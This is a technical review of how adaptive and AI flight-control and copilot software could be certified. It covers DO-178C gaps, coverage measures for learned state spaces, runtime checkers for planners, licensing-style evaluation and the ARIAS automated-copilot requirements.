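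### Checking the tests

The A-7 objectives cover whether the testing itself was adequate. The first is that test procedures, including the expected results, are correct. This is harder for an adaptive controller because the right output depends on what the controller has learned and whether it has finished adjusting. The second is that test results are correct and discrepancies are explained. The team thought this might be no harder for an adaptive controller, but that seems right only if testers reset the gains before each run. Otherwise, they might not know whether a command of 5.8 degrees instead of the expected 6 came from a fault or from learning.

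Two other A-7 objectives require tests for every high-level and low-level requirement. For these, the team suggested that the usual record linking each requirement to its tests also link it to analyses and simulations.

The mismatch is clearest in structural coverage. Suppose the code that updates the eight gains is eight lines with no branches. One run executes every line, which gives full statement coverage. It also satisfies the stricter measures for Levels B and A, because those concern decisions and this code has none. The tests therefore reach 100% coverage of the update code after trying one combination in 100 million. If the programmer adds an upper and a lower limit to every gain, three runs are enough: one with all the gains inside their limits, one with all above and one with all below.

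Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the coverage measure for Level A software, can be used to choose a few useful tests because the conditions are explicit in the code, but the code does not show which values of a learned gain matter.

As a substitute, Honeywell suggested static analysis tools and formal proofs covering every path through the program. The team conceded that these would still fall short of MC/DC, and that someone would need to invent an analytical way to measure how much of the learned state space the verification had covered.

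The two blank entries concern code added by the compiler and the coupling between software components. Coupling seems likely to cause trouble, because one component writes a learned gain and another reads it.

### The tools problem

All this analysis depends on software tools, which developers must qualify before relying on their output without checking it. Wilkinson and colleagues write in the main text that they found no need to amend the guidance on tool qualification. Their appendix lists difficulties with development tools that automatically generate adaptive code, and with verification tools meant to simulate all operating conditions or to exercise all the behaviour of a system that keeps changing. It offers no technique for dealing with the difficulties of either kind of tool.

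The two statements can both be true, since guidance can be sound but hard to follow. But the main text understates the difficulty. A tool meant to explore everything an adaptive controller might do has to handle the same enormous state space that the testers could not cover, and its developer has to show that it does so correctly. The team did ask for a study of gaps in tool capability and qualification.

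### What Honeywell recommended

The recommended strategy has three steps:

1. Carry out a safety assessment that produces a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.
2. Turn the claims in that argument into system requirements. These state when adaptation may engage, how far each learned value may move, and what happens if a value leaves its range.
3. Use DO-178C and its supplements to show that the software meets those requirements.

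The third step still includes testing, alongside inspection, simulation and proof. Regulators would give partial credit for results from analysis and inspection. They would also let the system engineers' models serve as software requirements and be used to verify the software. ARP4761, the safety assessment guidelines, contained only limited guidance on building safety cases at the time, and the team wanted it to include a method for doing so.

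Wilkinson and colleagues considered all this consistent with the existing framework and wrote that "no major change need be contemplated". On paper that is fair, because DO-333 already accepts mathematical analysis in place of some tests. In practice, an applicant would be relying on techniques that did not exist. The team named two:

- a way to divide the learned state space into a small number of equivalence classes, meaning groups of values so alike that checking one member is as good as checking them all;
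- a counterpart to structural coverage that measures how much of the learned state space the verification has reached.

The body of the study describes a third gap that the list omits. Developers add their own requirements as they work, and the system and safety engineers have to validate each one. The team knew of no reliable way to tell when this process had produced a complete set. Because the strategy depends on complete requirements, this gap may matter as much as the other two.

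The authors acknowledged other limits. They ran out of resources before finishing the appendix, and for some objectives they couldn't decide whether adaptation caused special difficulty. They studied only one type of system, though they thought their recommendations would probably apply more widely. They also noted that few developers knew how to use formal methods. They wanted someone to try the whole approach on a real adaptive controller, including flight tests, and suggested an L1 controller, which separates the speed of learning from robustness.

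### Progress on measuring coverage

More than a decade later, nobody seems to have produced the coverage measure Honeywell wanted. Researchers have proposed many for neural networks, but these record how strongly neurons respond to test inputs while the network's parameters stay fixed.

The measures have trouble even with that easier problem. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading measure that uses the spread of neuron outputs. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing reduces the measured coverage. The measure's inventors had proposed counting only tests that raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by as much as 10.42% in the experiments. Unlike structural coverage, which despite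 its faults here has a maximum of 100%, the measure also has no upper limit, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

Aviation researchers have concentrated on covering operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) proposes a structured way to show that engineers have covered the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The number of possible combinations of these conditions grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) adds a check that the data contain those conditions in the right proportions. Both papers address what goes into the system rather than what it has learned.

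Engineers can sometimes test a frozen network without sampling its inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes running a network on every point of a discretised input space, comparing each answer with a lookup table and storing every deviation. The result holds only for one set of parameters, so if the network kept learning, engineers would have to repeat all the tests after every update, or run them in advance for every combination of values the parameters might reach.

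Much less work has been done on software that adapts in operation. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey and research roadmap, found that direct applications of automated testing to such systems "remain scarce".

### Progress on dividing the learned state space

There has been more progress on equivalence classes. To see what one might look like, take a controller with three gains whose closed loop obeys

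x''' + k1·x'' + k2·x' + k3·x = 0

When all three gains are positive and fixed, this system is stable exactly when k1·k2 > k3. A tester who divided each gain into ranges separately would miss this relationship, because whether a value of k3 is acceptable depends on k1 and k2. But if the designer keeps k1 and k2 between 2 and 3, and k3 between 1 and 3, the smallest possible k1·k2 is 4 and the largest k3 is 3. Every combination is then stable, so the tester can treat the infinitely many settings as a single class.

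*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for neural networks. Its method starts from a trained network and looks for the largest box of parameter values in which the network still meets a chosen requirement. It checks a box by calculating the range of outputs the box could produce, which takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once. Developers may then retrain the network however they like, provided they move any parameter that leaves the box back to its edge. They don't need a separate coverage measure, because the proof covers every value in the box.

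The method's main weakness is that it often calculates ranges that are too wide. If k lies between 1 and 3, simple interval arithmetic puts k − k between −2 and 2, although the answer is always zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so in a deep network the method may leave the early layers almost no room to change. The experiments used image and text classifiers, and the guarantee concerned average accuracy. By one of the researchers' formulas, certifying an error rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 35,000 examples. Certifying it to within one in a million would take about 3.5 trillion, which rules out the statistical version for flight control.

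*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoided statistics by applying the idea to grid worlds small enough to list every state in which some action was dangerous. In one, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, then learned a second layout. After ordinary retraining, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the first layout's dangerous states, but on average only 10% of its complete journeys across that layout were safe. When its parameters were confined to a certified box, both figures were 100%, and the agent learned the second layout just as well.

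The guarantee covers only the original task. For Honeywell's controller, the equivalent would be the proof discussed earlier that a healthy aircraft is safe whatever the controller has learned. It wouldn't show that the damaged aircraft can fly. The method also needs a finite list of states. It labels an action dangerous only if harm could follow at the next step, but a bad elevator command may take several seconds to cause trouble.

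Unlike image classifiers, adaptive flight controllers change their gains while the aircraft is moving. A controller can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable as it moves between them, so the three-gain calculation above is not enough by itself. *Planning to Learn* (2026) treats the controller's parameter estimates as part of the system's state and computes which combinations of states and estimates the system could reach, allowing for bounded disturbances and changes in the estimates. Tracking how the errors depend on one another avoids some of the excess width of simple intervals. This method is closer to Honeywell's problem than certified boxes are, but its result is only as good as the bounds that the engineers supply.

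Other researchers do the proof once, for a whole family of parameter values. *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a Lyapunov function, like the toy proof, to limit the tracking error of an adaptive controller whose uncertain parameters lie within known bounds. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the system learns the bounds during operation. In one example, an aircraft avoiding an intruder must always have a manoeuvre available that takes it, with a margin, above the highest altitude the intruder could reach by the time they meet, or below the lowest. As evidence tightens the bounds, the aircraft gains more freedom, while the proof stays the same. In simulation, the adaptive version did better than a fixed one and did not crash.

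These designs support Honeywell's preference for analysis over testing, at least where engineers can state trustworthy bounds. None of them provides a general way to divide up or measure the learned state space of an arbitrary controller. The committee writing aviation's new machine-learning standard has postponed the problem, and the first issue of the draft presented by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) covers only "non-adaptive ML".

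## The Rockwell Collins and SIFT survey of adaptive and AI algorithms

For their March 2015 report to NASA, Rockwell Collins and SIFT surveyed the intelligent and adaptive algorithms that civil aircraft might use, sorted them by approach, and looked for obstacles to certifying each one. Honeywell had studied only a single flight controller. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected unmanned aircraft to fly in the same airspace as piloted ones, and software to make the high-level decisions that pilots normally make. In June they presented a ten-page version at a Denver conference on unmanned aircraft.

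Engineers can check a flight controller by comparing the aircraft's response with the pilot's command. Software that replaces the pilot's judgement also has to choose the command, and often nobody has a reference model of the right choice.

### Adaptive control and artificial intelligence

The survey separates adaptive control algorithms from artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms. The AI group includes machine learning and neural networks, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of safety methods for the car industry.

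Adaptive control starts with equations for the aircraft in which some values are unknown, and control engineers have spent about seventy years proving that the errors stay bounded and shrink. Much of AI starts with examples, rules or a score to maximise, and may need very little knowledge of how the aircraft flies. The two groups overlap, however. For example, researchers have combined adaptive control with reinforcement learning to land a simulated quadrotor on a moving platform.

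The table below shows the division with one adaptive controller and four kinds of AI. Its examples and uses are illustrative and do not reproduce the survey's list.

| Algorithm | What changes in operation | What stays fixed | A possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller | Control gains | The control equations, the learning rule and any limits | Keeping control after damage |
| Neural network that keeps learning | The weights, which are the numbers connecting its neurons | The layout of the network and the learning rule | Estimating engine wear |
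| Rule-based expert system | The facts it has been given and the conclusions it draws | The rules, and the program that applies them | Diagnosing a fault |
| Planner | The plan, and the information about weather, fuel and traffic | The search method and the description of what the aircraft can do | Choosing where to divert |
| Reinforcement learner | The estimated value of each action | The scores it tries to maximise and the learning rule | Deciding when to abandon a landing |

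Expert systems and planners can produce behaviour that no engineer wrote down, even without learning, because they combine fixed rules or actions in response to new situations. Freezing the parameters before flight therefore doesn't help with a planner, although it removes much of the difficulty for a neural network.

### Four gaps

Borg and colleagues report that the survey sorts the certification challenges into four categories: comprehensive requirements, verifiable requirements, documented design and transparent design.

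According to the survey, comprehensive requirements, which describe the system's behaviour completely, are the hardest to achieve. They are difficult for reinforcement learning, for example, because designers supply a score and leave the behaviour to the algorithm.

Suppose a small unmanned freighter learns when to abandon a landing in gusty wind. Its designers score a good landing as 10, a hard landing as −500 and a go-around, which means climbing away to try again, as −3. If the next approach is always calm and ends in a good landing, going around is worth 10 − 3 = 7. If continuing carries a probability p of a hard landing, it is worth

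10(1 − p) − 500p = 10 − 510p

The freighter should therefore continue whenever p is below 3/510, or about 0.6%. The three scores imply that it may risk one hard landing in every 170 gusty approaches, though nobody wrote that as a requirement. Designers who noticed this would have to raise the penalty from 500 to about 3 million to bring the acceptable risk down to one in a million.

Verifiable requirements are requirements that a tester can check. The survey's concern here is that engineers may be unable to set the pass criteria for a test while they are designing the system. Suppose the freighter keeps learning in service and updates its estimate Q of the value of continuing by

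new Q = Q + 0.1 × (result − Q)

After many good landings, Q is close to 10. Then a freak gust causes one hard landing, and Q drops to 10 + 0.1 × (−500 − 10) = −41. Going around is still worth 7, so the freighter now abandons every gusty approach and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. A tester needs to know the freighter's history before determining whether it should land in a certain wind. The usual remedy is to make the algorithm occasionally try the action with the lower estimated value, but here that means attempting a landing that the software predicts will go badly.

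Training the freighter in a simulator and then freezing Q would make its tests repeatable. The hidden requirement in the scores would remain.

The same category includes structural coverage, which engineers normally apply to code that lists the steps the computer carries out. It is unclear what the measure means for AI algorithms. In an expert system, for instance, engineers write rules such as "if oil pressure is low and oil temperature is high, suspect a leak", and a general-purpose program works out which rules apply. A few tests could run every line of that program, whether it has ten rules or a thousand.

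The size of a rule-based system strongly affects how hard it is to verify. If a fixed set of rules depends only on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible inputs, and a computer could test them all in under 18 minutes at one millisecond each. With 40 facts, it would need about 35 years. So a small expert system, although classed as AI, may be easier to verify than an adaptive controller.

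Documented design is difficult partly because certification needs detailed records, and the people who developed these algorithms rarely had certification in mind. Open-source contributors around the world wrote many of the AI algorithms, which makes it hard to reconstruct the documents and the links from requirements to code afterwards. A company could solve this for a planner or a rule engine by rewriting it under DO-178C, though that would be expensive. Rewriting helps much less with a neural network, because no requirement explains why one of its million weights is 0.37 rather than 0.36. Similarly, an undated FAA research plan describes current practice, which depends on tracing requirements down to a low level and on repeatable tests, as "not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies".

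A design is transparent if a regulator can understand and trust it. Regulators expect a conventional implementation, and unfamiliar algorithms make the system more complex. According to the survey, adaptive systems are also often non-deterministic, so the same input can give different outputs, which makes it harder to show that they contain no unintended functions.

That last complaint covers two things. The freighter's changing estimate, like Honeywell's controller, is repeatable if a tester restores its history. An algorithm that picks actions at random differs from run to run even with the same history. Engineers can usually make it repeatable by recording the sequence of random numbers, which helps an investigator replay a flight but can't be used to predict what the algorithm will do on the next one.

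### Breadth against depth

Both teams found that requirements were the central difficulty. Wilkinson and colleagues could use stability and bounded error, which control theory had already defined. No comparable criteria exist for choosing a diversion airport, and this is the main thing Honeywell's study could not have found by examining a flight controller.

The wider survey also raised the problem of inherited code. Honeywell assumed that a development team would follow DO-178C when it compared its controller with the standard, so it had little reason to consider algorithms that began as open-source projects.

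The four categories are broad, so one category can include several unrelated difficulties. For example, a gain with infinitely many possible values, a badly chosen score and a thousand interacting rules all make requirements hard to verify, but they need different remedies. The categories can show an applicant where to expect problems in certifying an expert system, but the applicant would still have to go through DO-178C objective by objective, as Honeywell did.

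### Possible remedies

The conference paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues offers mitigation strategies that "may make it possible to overcome these challenges". The US Air Force was working on much the same problem, and Borg and colleagues describe the results of its year-long study, which included workshops with industry, academia and government agencies. It called for research with five aims:

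- building up safety evidence through research, testing and operational trials, so that engineers can reuse it;
- using formal methods early in development, to reduce later testing;
- writing requirements precisely enough for tools to generate tests and trace links from them;
- restraining the system's decisions while it is running;
- combining different kinds of evidence into one safety case.

Precise requirements would make a system easier to verify and document, but designers could still omit a requirement without noticing. Restraining decisions in operation is the most useful of the five against incomplete requirements, because a list of prohibited behaviour is usually much shorter than a full description of correct behaviour, though it can also have omissions. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, later combined several such methods in a project for the US defence research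 agency DARPA.

A neural network can also be designed to withhold its answer when its confidence is low and hand the decision to a person. Borg and colleagues warn that a network may be confident and wrong where it has seen few training examples, so it needs to withhold its answer there as well. Engineers often assume that confidence is lowest near the border between two categories, such as "runway" and "taxiway", but this assumption is reliable only where the network has seen plenty of examples. A network trained only on dry runways would need some way to detect that a snowy runway is unlike its training examples.

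Later work supports combining methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review of certification research that found no single method was enough at every level of criticality, because formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural restrictions each satisfied only some objectives. The paper also notes that researchers have made machine learning compatible with conventional processes up to Level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs.

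### An onboard planner

Suppose an unmanned freighter has 60 minutes of fuel left when its destination closes. The planner has to choose a new airfield with a runway at least 1,200 metres long, and a route that lets the freighter land with at least 30 minutes of fuel remaining.

| Airfield | Flying time | Fuel left on landing | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 min | 35 min | 1,500 m |
| B | 40 min | 20 min | 2,500 m |
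| C | 20 min | 40 min | 900 m |

Only A satisfies both requirements. Then a storm on the route to A adds ten minutes, so the aircraft would land there with 25 minutes of fuel, and no airfield qualifies. A human pilot would probably still go to A, since fuel reserves are meant for emergencies. The planner can't do this unless somebody has decided in advance which rule it should break first and by how much, so the completeness gap appears even in this small problem with three airfields and two rules.

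Engineers cannot test the planner on every possible input. If it divides the surrounding airspace into 100 cells, each open or closed depending on the weather, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible weather maps, or about 10³⁰. But a separate program can easily check a finished plan by confirming that every cell on the route is open, adding up the flying time and looking up the runway length. The engineers can then require that the aircraft never start a plan the checker has rejected. This is another use of runtime assurance, and engineers can verify the checker as conventional software.

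This also helps with documentation. If the checker catches every unsafe plan, the planner may not need the highest assurance level, and a company might have a better case for using existing code. But the checker can't compensate for a planner that produces no plan. If the aircraft needs a new plan to land safely, a missing plan may be as serious as a bad one, and a lower assurance level would no longer be justified.

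Transparency depends on some small design choices, such as when a planner stops searching. Many planners return the best plan they have found when time runs out. With a two-second limit, the result may depend on how busy the computer is, so two identical tests could send the aircraft to different airfields. Stopping after a fixed number of candidate routes, such as 50,000, removes that source of variation, but the designers then have to show that the computer can always examine that many in the time available.

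Flying the last approved plan until a new one passes the check would not work as a fallback in this example, because the storm has ruined that plan. A better fallback would relax the rules in a fixed order. If the designers allowed the reserve to fall to 20 minutes before accepting a shorter runway, both A and B would qualify, and the planner could select A for its larger reserve. The checker and the planner would still rely on the same weather data. If the radar misses the storm, the planner will produce a dangerous route and the checker will approve it.

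A planner that also learns needs more checking. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) describes agents that start with a verified plan, change it during operation and reverify it after each change. The research showed in advance that certain kinds of change can't break certain kinds of property, so the agent can skip those checks. For example, removing an option from a plan can't make the aircraft enter closed airspace if no option led there before, but it might remove the only way to reach a runway. For other changes, the paper describes faster, incremental ways to recheck the plan. A failed check produces a counterexample, which helps the agent choose a different repair.

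### A pilot's licence for software

Pilots also learn, plan and meet situations that nobody listed in advance, and aviation authorities let them fly without a complete specification of their behaviour. Costello (2020), in a dissertation on naval aviation, notes that clearing an aircraft as safe to fly is an engineering process, while qualifying a military pilot depends largely on trust in that person's decisions when something goes wrong. If software takes over those decisions, authorities could perhaps license it in a similar way, with examinations, supervised experience and regular checks.

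Licensing is attractive because it tests judgement directly. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposes identifying what a human licence assesses and then working out how to assess the same quality in software. For instance, pilots must be able to read official notices about hazards and closures, so an examiner would test the software in scenarios where it has to act on such a notice. In the diversion example, the examiner might issue a notice that the runway at A is closed and check whether the planner stops sending the aircraft there.

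Authorities could also grant a licence in stages. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the example of driving licences, where drivers start with a learner's permit and can lose their licence if their performance gets worse. A planner might start by only advising a pilot, then be allowed to fly cargo over the sea, and lose its permission if its decisions became poor.

A licence examination is short and samples very little. In the United States, airline pilots normally need 1,500 hours of flying experience. If software flew 1,500 hours without a serious failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 500 hours. Designers of large aircraft usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing that by experience alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

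Examiners can accept so little evidence from people because they already know a lot about them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* gives the example of an unfamiliar noise that a pilot immediately recognises as bad. Examiners therefore don't need to test pilots on every noise. Software that passes the same examination might treat a new noise as irrelevant, and the examination would not reveal this.

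*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* raises the harder objection that differences between human operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing in the same way. If two pilots each have a one in a thousand chance of missing some hazard, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in a million. If a program has the same chance of missing it, two copies with the same inputs will both miss it one time in a thousand, and so will the copies in every other aircraft that meets the same conditions.

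Engineers can test one copy of an AI in depth and apply the results to every identical copy, whereas testing thousands of pilots in the same depth would be far too slow and expensive. Ten thousand simulators running at a hundred times normal speed could complete 3 billion hours in 125 days, but they would cover only the situations that someone had put into the simulator. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* concludes that software standards currently suit AI better than operator standards do, even when the AI does an operator's job. That seems right for anything whose failure could destroy an aircraft, though licence-style tests could add evidence about judgement that DO-178C provides no way to collect.

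Software that keeps learning separately in each aircraft loses much of that advantage. After a year, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have a thousand different versions of the software, and testing one would no longer be enough to judge the others, though they might still share the flaws they started with.

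## What an automated copilot would have to do: the requirements in the 2018 Honeywell and SRI study

An airliner has two pilots. One flies, while the other monitors the instruments, talks to air traffic control, runs checklists and speaks up when something looks wrong. They can swap, so each must be able to do both jobs. The project behind the 2018 study, Assurance Reasoning for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (ARIAS), asked what would have to change if a machine replaced one of them. It had four tasks:

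- identify the safety requirements that arise when a machine reduces, changes or eliminates a human's role;
- work out how safety assurance must change to match the new division of tasks and authority;
- work out what changes to the aircraft's architecture would keep flying at least as safe as it is now;
- identify the new verification methods such a machine would need.

The requirements come first because nobody can analyse the hazards of a copilot, or test it, before deciding what it should do.

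Alves and colleagues aimed at levels 8 and 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level automation scale. At level 8 the machine does the whole job and reports to the human only when asked, while at level 9 it decides whether to report. The team chose these levels partly because sharing a job between human and machine raises harder problems than full autonomy does. But its sample requirements are more cautious. One requires the machine to get the flying pilot's agreement before it extends the speed brakes, which is about level 5.

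### Four challenges

Current automation handles individual tasks, such as the autopilot holding a heading or the flight management computer following a route, and the pilots combine these into a flight. If thunderstorms lie across the route, a pilot reads the weather radar, picks a way round, asks the controller for permission, checks the fuel, changes the route and warns the cabin crew. A machine copilot would have to do all of this, which the Honeywell and SRI team calls the challenge of integration and autonomy. Engineers could write explicit requirements for every procedure, train the machine on the behaviour of human pilots, or give it a model of a complete flight from which it plans its actions as it goes. A machine can learn only the emergency procedures included in its training, and the team expected the first two approaches to be brittle in unforeseen circumstances.

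Crew resource management (CRM) is the practice of sharing tasks clearly, speaking up and listening to everyone's opinion. It dates from the 1978 crash of United Flight 173, whose crew ran out of fuel while dealing with a landing gear problem. A machine that takes part in CRM must sometimes persuade a pilot who is wrong. The captain of Air India Flight 855, for example, misjudged the aircraft's attitude in 1978 and held to his view despite attempts to correct him. Research on explainable AI usually assumes a neutral listener, but Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, suggests giving the machine a model of the pilot's beliefs so that it can search for an explanation that will change the pilot's mind. He adds that the human is sometimes right, as on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, so the machine must also take advice.

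An autopilot disconnects when conditions go beyond its certified limits. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. A machine copilot can't just hand over control, because a lone pilot may be busy fighting a cockpit fire. The Honeywell and SRI team calls this duty to keep flying "never give up". On Flight 447, a machine could have held pitch and thrust constant, which is the standard procedure for pilots. But no engineer could certify that as safe, because nobody knew the airspeed, and at that altitude there is little room between too slow and too fast.

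The team therefore proposed weaker certification requirements for such emergencies. It saw a risk that manufacturers might use the exception to avoid certifying difficult cases properly, and another that the machine might enter its emergency mode when nothing was wrong. The second risk is close to Rushby's earlier objection to automatic switchover. In this study, he and his co-authors thought that monitoring the whole flight could provide the necessary assurance.

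The fourth challenge, unconventional implementations, comes from how engineers would build the machine. Suppose a neural network uses a camera to look for ice on the wing, as a pilot does through the window. Engineers have no written requirement for what ice looks like, only example pictures, and changing a few pixels can completely change such a network's answer. Software that searches for a plan has a milder problem, which is that the search may run out of time.

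### From a flight to a requirement

To specify the automated copilot, Honeywell's team started with the work that two pilots do, rather than with a function the aircraft needed, as engineers had for the landing-gear horn.

The team wrote three scenarios: a cruise from Seattle to Phoenix, an approach to Phoenix, and an emergency landing after the copilot falls ill. Each lists events and the pilots' responses. The team then looked at critical events, such as a change of runway or a failed sensor. The scenarios are rough. In the approach, the aircraft is descending through 3,000 feet towards a point it should cross at 7,000. In the emergency, the pilot prepares to land in a soft field because no airport lies within 25 miles, though a cruising jet covers that distance in about three minutes.

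The team then used cognitive work analysis, a method that describes the constraints on a job instead of one fixed sequence of actions. They interviewed a pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets. For each function in each scenario, they recorded who performs it, what triggers it, what information it requires and what it produces.

The team derived about 170 stakeholder requirements from these records. The requirements describe in ordinary English what manufacturers, airlines, pilots and regulators need from the system, and they cover information, functions and communication.

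Finally, the team wrote examples of property-based requirements, an idea from Patrice Micouin. Each requirement constrains an observable property of the system under a stated condition. The requirements are written in English regular enough for software to translate into formal logic. In these requirements, "while" introduces a state, "where" a configuration, "when" a normal event and "if" an abnormal one.

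In the approach scenario, a pilot checks speed and altitude at a waypoint, but the work analysis found that pilots monitor their instruments continuously in every phase of flight. During a descent, for example, the altimeter reading should fall at the desired rate and agree with the vertical speed indicator. The corresponding stakeholder requirements are that the system shall continuously monitor the instruments, calculate its height above the terrain, and have data on where obstacles and cities are.

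None of these specifies a minimum altitude, so the team used an FAA rule that an aircraft over a congested area must stay 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet horizontally. If the machine is flying, this rule limits how it may descend. If it is monitoring, the property-based requirement is that the monitoring software "shall register 'below MSA'" (minimum safe altitude) and warn the pilots when the aircraft is over a congested area at or below that height.

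A tester can check this requirement. If the tallest roof nearby is 1,900 feet above sea level, the alert must appear at 2,900 feet. But the requirement is wrong because it omits the FAA rule's exception for take-off and landing. On a normal 3-degree approach at 140 knots, an aircraft spends about the last 80 seconds below 1,000 feet. The alert would therefore go off on every landing over a city, distracting the pilot when they need to concentrate.

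Adding the exception would take a few words. The mistake is much easier to spot in a sentence this exact than in "continuously monitor instruments", which is a good reason to use the notation, though spotting it still takes someone who knows about landings.

### Eleven kinds of task

The team grouped the pilots' tasks mainly by the abilities they call for. (It announced twelve groups but described eleven.)

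| Group | An example | What makes it hard to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument monitoring | Warn when too low over a city | A slow loss of airspeed may mean ice, and how much loss matters depends on the aircraft |
| System monitoring | Decide to abandon a landing | The decision rests on several other judgements |
| Environment monitoring | Judge the distance to cloud | The machine needs cameras or other sensors to replace eyesight |
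| Flight controls and navigation | Extend the speed brakes | Designers must decide whether the machine may act first |
| Flying manually | Turn left when a controller says so | A good pilot also turns smoothly |
| Crew communication | Explain why it refused an order | Pilots say things like "reset that" |
| Air traffic control | Recognise the call sign and reply | Accents and non-standard phrases vary |
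| Reference material | Look up a power setting | The pilot may have a different edition |
| Calculations | Work out the crosswind | Little, since formulas exist |
| Troubleshooting and checklists | Respond to a fuel leak | Some situations call for leaving the checklist |
| Ground manoeuvring | Stop for an obstacle near the wing | Snow and darkness hide obstacles |

Many requirements depend on others. For example, the requirement for abandoning a landing lists six conditions, any one of which is enough. One is an unstable approach, so the team also had to define a stable one. Among other criteria, the airspeed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it, and the aircraft must descend at no more than 1,000 feet per minute.

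If the machine can't complete a step of the fuel-leak checklist, the sample requirement has it tell the pilot and go on to the next. Elsewhere the team wanted the machine to assess whether to continue, start again or ask for help. That choice is the hardest part, but the checklist example leaves it out and the team gave no rule for making it.

### Communication and trust

Suppose the pilot orders the speed brakes out when the aircraft is too fast. In the team's example, the machine replies that the airspeed is too high and asks whether the pilot is sure. If the pilot asks why it refused an order, it must give a reason. (In another example the machine, as monitoring pilot, has to report a hardware fault to the monitoring pilot, which is itself. A tool that reads property-based requirements ought to catch that.)

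According to the study, whether the pilot may then insist depends on how much authority the designers give the machine. But its general principles require that the human be able to override automation in an emergency. That requirement protects a pilot who is right, as on Qantas 32, but it also means the machine could only keep trying to persuade a pilot who is wrong, like the captain of Air India 855.

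Alves and colleagues distinguish transparency from justification. A learned system is transparent if engineers can list its algorithm and parameters, but that doesn't help a pilot, who needs a justification like one a colleague would give, such as "I slowed down because I saw ice on the wing". The team also wanted pilots to have "calibrated" trust, based on experience of what the machine can and can't do, so that they don't keep overriding it from too little trust or stop watching it from too much.

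In an emergency, the machine may not have time to explain an assessment of the situation that differs from the pilot's. The team therefore wanted the machine to keep the pilot informed throughout the flight. But the team also wanted it to send fewer nonessential messages when the pilot is busy, and left how to balance these two goals to future research.

Even a routine update can cause a disagreement if an airline loads a new procedure into the machine before briefing the pilot. Each would then appear to the other to be making a mistake. The team thought the machine might have to tell the pilot about safety changes, but left open whether it should revert to the old procedure for other changes.

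### The work that nobody had to specify

Ordinary requirements engineering starts from functions and can leave out a great deal because a human will handle the rest. For example, nobody had to specify what to do if the landing-gear horn sounds during a cockpit fire. If a machine takes over the pilot's work, its requirements have to cover that work too.

An American flight rule shows how large it is. In an emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from the flight rules as far as needed to meet the emergency. That sentence is enough for a human, but engineers would have to decide which rules a machine in command may break, when, and in what order. The diversion planner that couldn't use its fuel reserve had this problem with only two rules.

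One stakeholder requirement is that the system shall know when to expect deviation from standard operating procedures. This describes an ability but doesn't specify anything an engineer could build. Other requirements still have "XX" where a number of seconds should be.

Starting from the crew's work is still better than starting from a list of aircraft functions, because it includes tasks the list would miss, such as checking that the other pilot is conscious. However, it captures only what pilots can put into words, and the team had interviewed one pilot about three parts of a flight. The team acknowledged that a complete set of requirements for a real system would take much more work.

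### What the second pilot contributes

NASA Langley and the FAA tested the value of a second pilot in an experiment that NASA published in September 2017. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes the design. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. They flew as a normal crew of two, as a crew with one pilot resting behind a device that blocked sight and sound, or alone. Besides normal flights, they faced six kinds of problems, including unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak and runaway rudder trim.

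Every flight ended in a safe landing, but when something went wrong, pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than in the other two arrangements, and they dropped tasks. Two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately, and followed the flight path more closely. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and made more when alone than when a colleague was resting. The researchers had not finished analysing the errors when they published.

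The safe landings are weak evidence that one pilot is enough, because the experiment was far too small to show that bad outcomes would be rare enough for an airline. The pilots rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing failed. Their ratings may be biased because pilots have jobs to protect, but the workload results support them.

The experiment used an ordinary cockpit with no new automation, so it measured the effect of losing a pilot without replacing them. Its details are useful to anyone specifying an automated replacement. When the rudder trim ran away, the second pilot provided extra physical strength. Some crews knew of a suitable airport that airlines seldom use, or knew that losing the generators would affect cabin pressure, an effect the checklist did not mention. The ARIAS team had trouble capturing this kind of knowledge in requirements.

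A second pilot also matters when the first falls ill. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from the 1980s. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and in each the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all of them in single-pilot operations. These data may exaggerate the contrast, because they might not include lone pilots who fainted briefly and recovered.

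### The rules on smaller crews

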